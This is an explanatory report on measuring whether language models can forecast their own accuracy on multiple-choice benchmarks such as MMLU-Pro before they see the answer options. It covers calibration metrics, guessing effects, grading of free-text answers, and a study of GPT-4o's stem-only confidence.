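# Can language models tell whether they will answer a multiple-choice question correctly before seeing the options?

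## What is a model being asked when the options are withheld?

A multiple-choice question has a stem, the text that poses the problem, and a list of options, one of which is correct. Test writers call the wrong options distractors. Researchers use these questions to measure language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely because a computer can grade the reply by checking a single letter. They often also want to know how sure the model was, because a model that reports 90% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time will mislead anyone who relies on that number.

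*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) distinguishes two broad ways to get such a number. Verbalised confidence is what the model states in its output, while token confidence is what a researcher computes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. Verbalised confidence has the advantage of working with commercial models that return only text. It is retrospective when the model states it about an answer it has already given, and prospective when the model states it before answering.

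Prospective confidence is attractive because a system could act on it before generating an answer, for example by sending a hard question to a stronger model or declining to answer. Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that such schemes assume a model's stated confidence carries information about its ability on the question at hand, an assumption that needs checking.

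In most studies of prospective confidence, the model reads the question and its options, then predicts whether it will choose correctly. A few studies also withhold the options, so the model must predict from the stem alone. Both designs measure confidence "before answering", so they are easy to confuse, but the model's task is different in each.

### The question sets

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of questions. The oldest is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, the social sciences and the hard sciences. Students gathered them by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has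 four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The test portion has 14,079 questions according to the original paper, but 14,042 according to later accounts such as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Subjects range from 91 to 1,534 questions, with a median of 173, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which leaves out MMLU's "miscellaneous" subject. A few large subjects therefore strongly affect an average over all of MMLU.

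By 2024 the best models were all scoring 86 to 87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. They then added science and engineering problems from other sources and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra distractors to bring the number of options from four up to ten. Reviewers later removed any distractors that turned out to be correct, so 83% of the 12,032 questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47. The questions cover 14 disciplines. Many of them require calculation or several steps of reasoning, so a model stating its confidence in advance has to predict whether work it has not yet done will succeed.

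GPQA (the Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark) is much smaller. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), domain experts wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and skilled non-experts with ample resources got only 34% of them right.

### Two targets for one prompt

Suppose a model sees only the stem "Which element has atomic number 74?" and is asked how likely it is to get the question right. The model has not been told under what conditions it would be answering.

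Suppose a model is asked how confident it is on a question whose correct answer is tungsten, before it sees the options. The request might mean "Could you produce 'tungsten' from the stem alone?", in which case the stated confidence should match the model's options-free accuracy, the share of such questions it answers correctly without seeing options. Or it might mean "Will you pick tungsten when the options are tungsten, tantalum, rhenium and osmium?", in which case the confidence should match its multiple-choice accuracy. A model that half-remembers the periodic table might reasonably give a low number under the first reading and a high one under the second. If the prompt doesn't specify which is meant, the model has to pick a reading, and the researcher may score it on the other.

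It helps to treat the confidence stage and the answering stage separately, since the options can be visible or hidden at each.

| | Options hidden when answering | Options visible when answering |
|---|---|---|
| **Options hidden when stating confidence** | "Can you answer this from the stem alone?" (options-free accuracy) | "Will you choose correctly once the options appear?" (multiple-choice accuracy) |
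| **Options visible when stating confidence** | "Could you have answered this without the list?" (options-free accuracy) | "Will you choose correctly from this list?" or "Did you?" (multiple-choice accuracy) |

Moran and Whiting asked both questions about options-free accuracy, using 1,000 randomly drawn MMLU-Pro questions and a set of recent models from several developers. In their prospective prompt, they gave the model only the stem, told it that it would face this question, and asked whether it could answer correctly without seeing the choices. This reveals that options exist but not what they are. They used their counterfactual prompt only when the model had already answered correctly with the options. They showed it the stem and all the options, told it that it had answered correctly with their help, and asked whether it could have done so without them. Here the model sees the options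 when it judges its confidence.

More commonly, the model sees the options throughout. In the basic prompt from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the model reads the question with its options and returns an answer and a confidence together, for example the letter D and "90%". This is retrospective confidence, because the model gives the number just after the letter.

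For some designs, it is unclear whether the model saw the options when it stated its confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, collected confidence and answers in separate prompts, and the answering prompt told the model to select an option letter. Their method keeps the answer out of the confidence stage, but the confidence prompt refers only to "the questions", which could mean the stems alone or the stems with their options. The method's name, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, does not imply that the options were hidden.

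Studies rarely hide the options when the model states its confidence and then show them when it answers, which is the setup that corresponds to forecasting an exam score blind. A mismatch between what the model estimates and what is scored is also most harmful in this setup, because a prompt with only the question stem encourages the model to estimate what it can recall, while the score includes any effect of seeing the options.

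### What guessing does to the numbers

The simplest thing a list contributes is luck. Take a model that knows a share *k* of the answers outright and guesses evenly among *n* options on all the rest. Its options-free accuracy is *k*. Its multiple-choice accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

because it collects all the answers it knows plus one in *n* of those it doesn't. With *k* = 0.4 and four options, that is 0.4 + 0.6/4, or 55%. With ten options it is 0.4 + 0.6/10, or 46%.

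Suppose this model outputs "40%" for every question. That exactly matches its accuracy without options, but it is 15 points below its accuracy on a four-option test and 6 points below its accuracy on a ten-option test. The model's self-knowledge is the same in all three comparisons.

The mismatch can also make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose another model can recall only 20% of the answers but reports 40% confidence, twice what it should. On a four-option test, guessing on the rest raises its accuracy to 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40%, which matches its reported confidence. The gap between the two accuracies is (1 − *k*)/*n*, so it is widest when the model can recall the least. With four options, the gap is 22.5 points at *k* = 0.1 and 2.5 points at *k* = 0.9. Scoring against the wrong target therefore hides the most overconfidence on hard questions, where one would most want to catch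 it.

Rearranging the formula gives a rough estimate of *k* from a published multiple-choice score *A*: *k* = (*nA* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For example, a score of 55% on four-option questions gives a *k* of 40%. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that guesses are spread evenly across the options.

Luck also limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model with *k* = 0.4 gives high confidence on every question it can answer from recall and low confidence on the rest. Without options, the separation is perfect. With four options, 15 of every 55 correct answers are low-confidence lucky guesses, and the AUROC (the chance that a random correct item got higher confidence than a random wrong one) drops to about 0.86. With ten options, it is about 0.93. So stem-only confidence may get a less than perfect AUROC on a multiple-choice test even if it perfectly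 tracks what the model can recall.

### Why real models depart from the formula

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the *n* options. Real models can be in other states, and in most of them, seeing the options gives the model a better than 1/*n* chance of answering correctly.

A model that can't recall an answer may still be able to rule some options out. If it can rule out two of four, its guesses succeed half the time, and the model with *k* = 0.4 scores 70% instead of 55%. Some ways of narrowing the options require no knowledge of the subject. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, describe familiar tricks of human test-takers, such as discarding absurd options or choosing the one that includes all the others. They also found that, in sets of exam questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology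 and general science, correct answers tend to be concepts that appear more often in large bodies of text. Always picking the option most prevalent in Wikipedia, without looking at the stem, scored up to 9.0% above guessing.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question stem. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro were meant to make guessing harder. They do lower the success rate of random guessing, but they also seem to have introduced new cues to the correct option. Even without this training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. If the success rate on unknown answers is 23% instead of 10%, the model with *k* = 0.4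 scores about 54% on a ten-option test, almost what the plain formula gives for four options. That figure is only illustrative, because the 23% is an average over all questions, not just the ones a model doesn't know, and because, as Chandak and colleagues note, a model that can see the stem won't necessarily use such cues.

Options can also help a model recognize an answer it would not have produced, much as people often pick out from a list a name they couldn't recall. Chandak and colleagues give an MMLU-Pro example in which DeepSeek v3 chooses the correct option when given the list but answers incorrectly when given only the stem. They also observed that models typically work out an answer first, as if there were no list. If the result matches none of the options, they try again or go through the options one at a time. Used this way, the list serves as an error check for calculations as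 well as facts.

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the options lowered accuracy by over 20% across models on questions from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, that human annotators judged answerable without them. The best model scored 60% without options. Even with only four options, guessing on the questions it missed would add just ten points, so the rest of the drop presumably comes from some mix of elimination, cues and recognition.

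Attractive distractors can lower a model's score. A model that firmly believes element 74 is tantalum will pick tantalum whenever it is listed, rather than guess evenly. If the model with *k* = 0.4 has misconceptions about a further 20% of the questions, and the options include the wrong answer it believes each time, it guesses only on the remaining 40% and scores 0.4 + 0.4/4, or 50%. Good test writers aim for distractors of this kind, and Wang and colleagues intended the added options in MMLU-Pro to be plausible. If the model's wrong answer isn't listed, the model can use its absence to recognize the mistake.

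A model that forecasts its multiple-choice accuracy without seeing the options has to estimate both its own knowledge and how tempting or easy to rule out the wrong options will be. Unless the prompt states the number of options, it also can't calculate the chance that a random guess would be right.

### Stems that cannot stand alone

For many questions, accuracy without the options is hardly meaningful. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives this sample stem from MMLU: "Which of the following is true for Br2 at standard temperature and pressure?" The listed answer is that bromine is a red-brown volatile liquid. Without the list, any true statement about bromine would answer the question, but a grader comparing replies with the listed answer would mark most of them wrong. If a model declines to claim it can answer such a stem, that shows it recognized the phrase "which of the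 following", but is little evidence of how much chemistry it knows.

These stems are common. Chandak and colleagues had people filter MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond for questions that are specific enough to answer without the options and have a single correct answer, and they removed more than half of the questions. The remaining questions leaned towards science and engineering, where unique answers are more common.

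Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, automated the same kind of filter. They needed open-ended questions in several languages and started from the 14,042 test questions of a multilingual version of MMLU, using the English text for the filtering. A keyword search first removed stems tied to the format: those containing "following" or "options", those with blanks to fill in, those that ask the reader to judge a pair of statements, and those that ask for a true or false claim. They then had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate each remaining stem from 1 to 10 on how well one could answer it without the choices. Their instructions to GPT-4.1 anchor the scale with examples:

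- 1 to 2: the stem sets no clear task ("Oxygen is used:").
- 3 to 4: there is a task, but it depends on a comparison only the list supplies ("Which set of integers is in order from least to greatest?").
- 5: one can answer, in many reasonable ways ("The advantages of X-rays include").
- 6 to 7: the topic is limited, but the expected answer still varies ("What is one function of the liver?").
- 8 to 9: the stem strongly limits the answer ("What gas do plants primarily absorb during photosynthesis?").
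- 10: exactly one answer fits ("Calculate 15 × 12.").

Kyriakou and colleagues kept stems that scored 8 or more. Their table of scores covers 7,415 stems, so the keyword search must have removed 6,627, or 47% of the original set. The rating removed another 3,200 and left 4,215, or 30% of the test questions. Lowering the cut-off to 7 would have added only 303 stems, but raising it to 9 would have removed another 2,291. The ratings come from a single model. The procedure also still relies on a lenient grader, because a stem such as "The enzymes of glycolysis are located in the", which should score 8 to 9 under the instructions, could fairly draw either "cytoplasm" or "cytosol".

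The retained set also gives a realistic value for *k*. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, got 40% of the English questions right without seeing the options, answering in a few words and without extended reasoning.

A filter of this kind is nearly essential for studying options-free accuracy. Moran and Whiting's 1,000 questions are a random draw from MMLU-Pro, which a program split into stem and options. If the finding of Chandak and colleagues applies here, a large share of those stems can't be answered without their options, so some of the variation in a model's yes and no answers may reflect the form of the stem. The case for filtering is less clear when the model is forecasting its multiple-choice accuracy. The bromine stem is a fair prompt for "will you get this right once you see four statements about bromine?", and filtering it out changes which questions the forecast is about.

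### Ways of asking

Researchers also have to decide how the model should express its confidence. A percentage is the most direct form. A prompt that specifies what the model is predicting might read: "You will see four options for this question, one of them correct. How likely are you, from 0 to 100%, to choose it?" Xiong and colleagues used a 0 to 100 scale. Kim and Kang's main setup shows the model no options and asks for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, but the model gives the probability after its guess, so the judgment is retrospective. With percentages, researchers can check calibration question by question and rank questions by confidence. However, Xu and colleagues, summing up earlier work, report that simple prompts usually produce figures between 80% and 100%, which leaves few distinct values for ranking.

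One variant is to ask the model for several guesses, with a probability for each. Without options, the model has to supply its own candidates, and a strong runner-up suggests that seeing a list might help it or tempt it into a wrong answer. But this method makes the model answer, so its confidence is no longer a prediction made before answering.

A yes/no reply is cruder than a numerical estimate. Moran and Whiting's stem-only prompt asks for a brief explanation and then a "true" or "false" on whether the model can answer. They chose this format because they were comparing models, and models from different providers use numerical scales differently. A yes/no reply shows which side of a threshold a question falls on but not where the threshold is, and models differ widely in how readily they say yes. The share of yes replies is also not an estimate of accuracy. A model with a 60% chance of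 answering each question correctly would be right to say "yes, I think so" every time, and its 100% yes-rate against 60% accuracy would not be overconfidence in any useful sense. Asking for an explanation adds a complication, since some models use it to work out the answer (inline solving).

Xu and colleagues borrowed a third form from psychology experiments on human test-takers. They gave the model ten questions at once and asked it to "estimate how many you can answer correctly", as a number from 0 to 10. In a comparison condition, the model estimated its score retrospectively, after answering the ten questions. Both the estimate and the number correct are counts over the whole batch, so researchers can compare them directly. The estimate doesn't show which questions the model expects to miss, so it can't measure discrimination within a batch. The comparison is also noisy, because a model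 with 55% accuracy will score anywhere from 4 to 7 on most batches of ten, and no whole number matches its expected 5.5. A single batch therefore provides little evidence about calibration.

Finally, a prompt can ask for words: "Choose one: almost certain, likely, unsure, unlikely." Kim and Kang note that models can express confidence in words or in numbers. These categories are ordered, which is enough to test whether a model answers questions marked "likely" correctly more often than those marked "unsure". Testing calibration also requires assigning a percentage to "likely", and the result depends on the percentage chosen. Coarse categories also make the two targets harder to tell apart, since a model could reasonably answer "unsure" at 40%, 46% or 55%.

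## How is the match between confidence and accuracy measured?

Stated confidence can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if the numbers match how often the model is right, so that the model answers about 70% of its "70%" questions correctly. It discriminates if the model gives higher numbers to the questions it gets right than to those it gets wrong, even if those numbers don't match its accuracy. Some researchers use these words differently. Moran and Whiting, for example, use "calibration" for the ability to rank questions, which this report calls discrimination.

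### Ten questions, two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every question. Model B's is 95% on the seven it gets right and 85% on the three it gets wrong. Let $c_i$ be the confidence on question $i$, from 0 to 1, $y_i$ the grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and $N$ the number of questions.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

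$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. It is zero for Model A and 22 points for Model B, which has an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 70%. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, took this measure from psychology and applied it to eleven models on six question sets. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a gap of 9 points. In the multiple-choice sets, the models saw the options and gave each one a probability along with their answer. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so a model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half gets a perfect score of zero.

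Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of that cancelling. It sorts the questions into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its number of questions $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

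All of Model A's questions fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is 0. Model B has seven questions in the top bin with a gap of 0.05, and three in the next bin down with a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

AUROC, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, measures discrimination. Ties count half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i = c_j), \quad \text{where } y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0$$

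There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Model A has the same confidence in both answers in every pair, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. Model B is more confident in the right answer in every pair, so it scores 1.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and grade, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. Model B scores (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.85²)/10, or about 0.22.

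| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.22 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Model A has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC is no better than chance because it gives every question the same confidence. Model B has a perfect AUROC but a poor ECE because it states the wrong confidence levels. Their Brier scores are nearly equal because the Brier score penalizes both faults, and each model's entire penalty comes from its one fault.

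Model A is better for estimating how many errors to expect in a thousand answers. Only Model B can show which questions to pass to a stronger model, namely those where its confidence is below 90%. Model B's fault is also easier to correct, because a user who has noticed the pattern can read "95%" as "right" and "85%" as "wrong". Model A gives the same confidence for every answer, so relabelling that number can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

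A model can also get an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, even if it could estimate its chance on each question more precisely. The Brier score doesn't have this weakness, because it is lowest on average when the model states its actual chance of being right on each question. If that chance is 70%, the average score is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

Some real models behave like Model B, though slightly less extremely. Kim and Kang tested small open models that saw no options and gave their confidence just after answering. Confidence averaged 91% on right answers and 81% on wrong ones, but the individual scores for right and wrong answers overlapped a great deal, and the average AUROC was 0.70.

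### Yes/no replies and batch estimates

When a model replies only "yes, I can answer this" or "no", most of this machinery has nothing to work on. Three numbers remain: the share of all questions that get a yes (the yes-rate), the share of correctly answered questions that get a yes (the hit rate, $H$), and the share of wrongly answered questions that get a yes (the false-alarm rate, $F$). A right answer beats a wrong one when the model said yes to the first and no to the second, and ties when it gave both the same reply. Working through the cases gives

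$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}$$

which is the average of the hit rate and the rate at which the model correctly says no.

If a model says yes to six of the seven questions it gets right and two of the three it gets wrong, its yes-rate is 80%, its hit rate is 86% and its false-alarm rate is 67%, so its AUROC is about 0.60. If Model B had to reply yes or no, its AUROC would depend on its cut-off for saying yes. It would stay at 1 with a cut-off at 90%, but a cut-off at 80% would make the model say yes to everything and lower its AUROC to 0.5, even though its confidence on each question would be the same. A low AUROC on yes/no replies can therefore mean either that the model can't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, or only that its cut-off is too low.

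Moran and Whiting also use an F-score, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of yes replies that go with a right answer. The weighting can be adjusted to penalize overconfidence more or less heavily. With equal weights, the model that answers yes to eight questions has a precision of 75% and an F-score of 0.80. A model that answers yes to all ten has a precision of 70%, a hit rate of 100% and an F-score of 0.82. The second model scores higher even though its replies are uninformative, so an F-score means little unless it is compared with the score for always answering yes.

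A single estimate for a whole batch doesn't show which questions the model expects to miss. With many batches, though, researchers can check whether the estimate rises and falls with the score, which tests whether the model can tell an easy batch from a hard one. Xu and colleagues did this across subjects and levels of difficulty.

Chance raises ECE when there are few batches, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out. The accuracies that Xu and colleagues report for expert-level biology are all consistent with a total of 70 questions, which would make seven batches. On seven batches, a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy would show an ECE of around 5 points if all its estimates fell in one bin, and up to about 12 points if each batch fell in its own bin. Small differences in ECE between methods on such a subject are therefore weak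 evidence that one method is better calibrated.

### Where the scores mislead

ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. With five bins instead of ten, all of Model B's answers are in the 80–100% bin, and its ECE drops from 0.29 to 0.22. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the overconfidence. The choice of bins may matter less in larger samples. Kim and Kang, who had between 734 and 1,155 questions per model and dataset, replaced ten-bin ECE with three measures that have no fixed bins. The difference in calibration error between verbalised and token confidence changed by 0.027 or less on average, and the largest single change was 0.092.

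Binning is more awkward because models often state their confidence in round numbers. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Round numbers made up 91% of the confidence replies from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. A reply of exactly 90% falls on the boundary between two bins, so its placement is a matter of convention. Michael and colleagues put it in the lower bin in their formula but in the upper one in their plots, and they gave replies of exactly 100% a separate bin. Using bins with equal numbers of answers doesn't solve the problem, because a boundary may have to split a large group of identical replies.

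Bunching also affects AUROC. Suppose a model says 90% on all seven questions it gets right and on two of the three it gets wrong, and 60% on the third wrong one. Its confidence differs in 7 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The other 14 pairs are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.67. A finer scale might or might not have shown a better ranking.

The mix of questions can affect AUROC more than any of this. A test of 100 questions might have 50 ordinary ones, of which the model gets half right, with confidence unrelated to whether it is right. Another 25 are trivial, and the model gets them all right with very high confidence. The last 25 are impossible, and it gets them all wrong with very low confidence. The AUROC for the whole test is 0.875, even though it is 0.5 on the ordinary questions. When a model answers without options, stems that make no sense without them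 can have the same effect as the impossible questions. In Moran and Whiting's data, the link between confidence and performance collapsed once they removed the questions on which all models agreed.

Differences in accuracy between models distort comparisons of their calibration. If two models always state 80% confidence, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, their ECEs are 0 and 0.30. A single model's calibration can also change with the difficulty of the test. When a guess at an age of death had to be within one year, the models Michael and colleagues studied stated 34% confidence on average and had a 10% chance of being right, but on the easiest versions they tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is the statistical one that confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, so accuracy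 falls more than confidence when a test gets harder.

The age-at-death task is useful here because nearly all the models do equally well on it. Ten of the eleven scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, based on each guess's chance of success in US life tables. Their ECEs ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3, so the spread must come from differences in confidence rather than accuracy.

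Brier scores also need to be read against the model's accuracy. A model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question scores 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, so a score of 0.15 is respectable in the first case and poor in the second. AUROC doesn't depend directly on accuracy, but it becomes unstable when a model makes few mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model that stated its confidence alongside its answers to 99 trivia questions without options. The model got only nine wrong, so moving one of those from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11.

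Kim and Kang's figures give a sense of how much it matters to score options-free confidence against multiple-choice accuracy. Without options, their models got 49% right on average over three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia questions that never had options), SciQ (science exam questions) and part of MMLU. With options, the same models averaged 91% on SciQ and 75% on MMLU. Stated confidence of 81% to 91% is more than 30 points too high by the options-free standard and roughly right by the multiple-choice one. (The averages cover slightly different sets of questions, so this comparison is rough.)

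The mismatch also changes which questions the model is counted as answering correctly. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer hard mathematics questions with and without options, then compared the two sets of grades using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when the grades match perfectly. Agreement was only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the correct option on questions it couldn't answer without options. Confidence scores that ranked all of the model's correct answers without options above its wrong ones would therefore do much worse at ranking its multiple-choice answers.

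### Grading without a list

Scoring against the right target means grading free-text answers, which introduces errors. A computer can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters, but a person or program has to judge whether a free-text answer of "W" is acceptable for "tungsten".

String comparison is the easiest way to grade answers. Kim and Kang count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. When they required an exact match instead, average accuracy on the same answers fell from 49% to 39%, which by itself raises measured overconfidence by about ten points. Both rules can misgrade answers. If the reference answer is "tungsten", exact matching rejects "tungsten metal", and containment accepts "either tungsten or tantalum".

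The alternative is to have another language model grade the answers, which works much better when the grader sees the reference answer. On the mathematics questions, where software can check answers by rule, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3 agreed with the rule-based grades at π = 0.72 when it judged correctness without the reference, and at 0.98 when it only checked whether the answer matched the reference. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 at matching. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent models that had the reference agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. When strong models graded without it, their mistakes were mostly accepting wrong answers. These results cover only the questions that passed the study's filtering, so they don't show how well models grade answers to stems that allow several answers.

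Some judges rate answers instead of marking them right or wrong, so the researcher has to choose a pass mark. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, a judge rated free-text answers from 0 to 100. On the median version of the test, about 80% of answers got a rating strictly between 0 and 100, and the measured advantage of multiple choice grew as the pass mark rose. The judge used the text of the correct option as the reference answer, so a model that described the right event in other words could lose credit.

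Marking right answers as wrong makes a model look more overconfident than it is. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that string matching had marked wrong, and found cases such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". Correcting these errors and removing one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. They didn't check the answers marked right, so their audit could only raise accuracy. In the ten-question example, marking one of Model B's right answers as wrong raises its overconfidence from 0.22 to 0.32 and lowers its AUROC from 1 to 0.875.

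If the errors are random, the damage to AUROC is at least predictable. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that flips each grade with probability $p$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

Random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, which makes a model's self-knowledge look weaker than it is. If one grade in ten is flipped, and right and wrong answers are equally common, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a perfect AUROC becomes 0.90. If seven answers in ten are right, the same error rate lowers a perfect AUROC to about 0.87.

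Grading errors that correlate with the model's confidence are worse, because they can push the score in either direction. Suppose a model is less confident on questions that need a long answer, and a string-matching grader wrongly rejects long answers more often. The low confidence will then seem to predict mistakes that the model didn't make. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed this effect with answer length. Under several common text-similarity graders, answer length alone was competitive with established measures of uncertainty. Under language-model judges, which agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, length ranked last.

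Language-model judges can have biases of this sort too. Santilli and colleagues suggest that an answer's vocabulary or style might influence a judge and could also correlate with the model's stated confidence. They warn against using the same model to judge answers and to supply the confidence. Grading problems may also affect some models more than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models the same news questions with and without options, and grading disagreements were concentrated in paraphrased Russian and French answers and in the wordier replies of Claude and Gemini Flash.

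Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges that use different models and instructions, then averaging the results. In their tests, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges roughly halved it.

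## Does confidence stated without the options predict which questions a model gets right?

The little evidence available suggests that confidence stated without the options only weakly predicts which questions a model gets right. Moran and Whiting's study appears to be the only direct test on multiple-choice questions, and it measured how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones for just one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. GPT-4o's confidence separated them better than chance, but no better than a simple statistical model that used only surface features of the question, such as its length.

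### How the test worked

Between February and April 2026, Moran and Whiting questioned 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six question sets, and in five of them they split each item into a minimal question and removable helpful material. For SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the removable material was the Wikipedia passage. For competition mathematics, it was a worked solution with the final answer blanked out. For MMLU-Pro, it was the list of options, so the models stated their confidence without seeing the options.

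Every model got the same prospective prompt, which shows only the stem and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no. The models also had to answer from the stem alone, and another language model judged whether each free-text answer meant the same as the correct option. The AUROC results below use those grades, so the prompt and the score both concern accuracy without the options. However, the results don't directly show how well a model can forecast its score on the ordinary ten-option test.

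Results from the counterfactual prompt, which asks whether the model could have answered correctly without the options, are harder to interpret. Each model gets this prompt only for questions it has already answered correctly with the options, so different models judge different sets of questions, and each model judges after learning that its answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, in an analysis that pooled the models, prospective confidence in a question correlated positively with the models' accuracy on it (0.38), while counterfactual confidence correlated negatively (−0.31). The AUROC results come from the prospective prompt.

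### What predicts GPT-4o's correct answers

A single yes or no can't rank questions finely. For a closer look, Moran and Whiting picked one representative model per question set, with accuracy and a yes-rate near the median, and gave it the same confidence prompt 20 times per question. They ran it at temperature 1, a setting that lets a model's replies vary from run to run. The share of yes replies then works as a graded confidence score. (The caption to their results calls this score a binary self-assessment, but the text describes the 20-reply version.)

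GPT-4o was the representative for MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting compared its yes-rate with several other ways of predicting which stems it would answer correctly:

| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own yes-rate | 20 replies to the stem-only prompt | 0.632 |
| Consensus of all the models | One yes/no reply from each model | 0.630 |
| Question features | 19 surface features of the question | 0.635 |
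| Question and confidence reasoning | The same, plus 21 features of GPT-4o's explanation of its yes or no | 0.706 |
| Question and answer text | Question features, plus 21 features of GPT-4o's attempted answer | 0.657 |
| All of the text | All 61 features | 0.717 |

An AUROC of 0.632 is better than chance but not very useful. A model that predicted its own success with a yes or no would have roughly this AUROC if it said yes to 70% of the questions it gets right and 44% of those it gets wrong. If it got half the questions right overall, answering only when it said yes would raise its accuracy from 50% to 61%, but it would have to decline 43% of the questions.

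The consensus of all the models, which averages their yes/no replies about their own abilities, predicted GPT-4o's results as well as GPT-4o itself did. Most of those replies came from models that were not judging GPT-4o. The other models therefore seem to have extracted information from the question stems that was about as useful as whatever GPT-4o extracted.

The question-features predictor is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature from graded examples. Its features include word count, reading difficulty, negations, mathematical notation and whether the question is a "what", "how" or "which" question. None of its features encodes knowledge of chemistry or law, yet the predictor matched GPT-4o. If about half the answers were right, the sampling error on an AUROC from 1,000 questions would be roughly ±0.03, so the top three rows of the table are effectively tied.

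The jump to 0.706 is more than twice that margin, so it is probably real. For this result, the regression also uses features of the explanation GPT-4o wrote before its yes or no. These include counts of hedges such as "maybe", causal words such as "because", self-corrections such as "wait", and words such as "stuck" and "guess" that earlier researchers had linked to wrong answers. Explanation length seems to matter most. In the version with all 61 features, it had the largest weight, and longer explanations predicted wrong answers on every question set. However, the same appendix also describes length effects as close to zero on retrieval questions.

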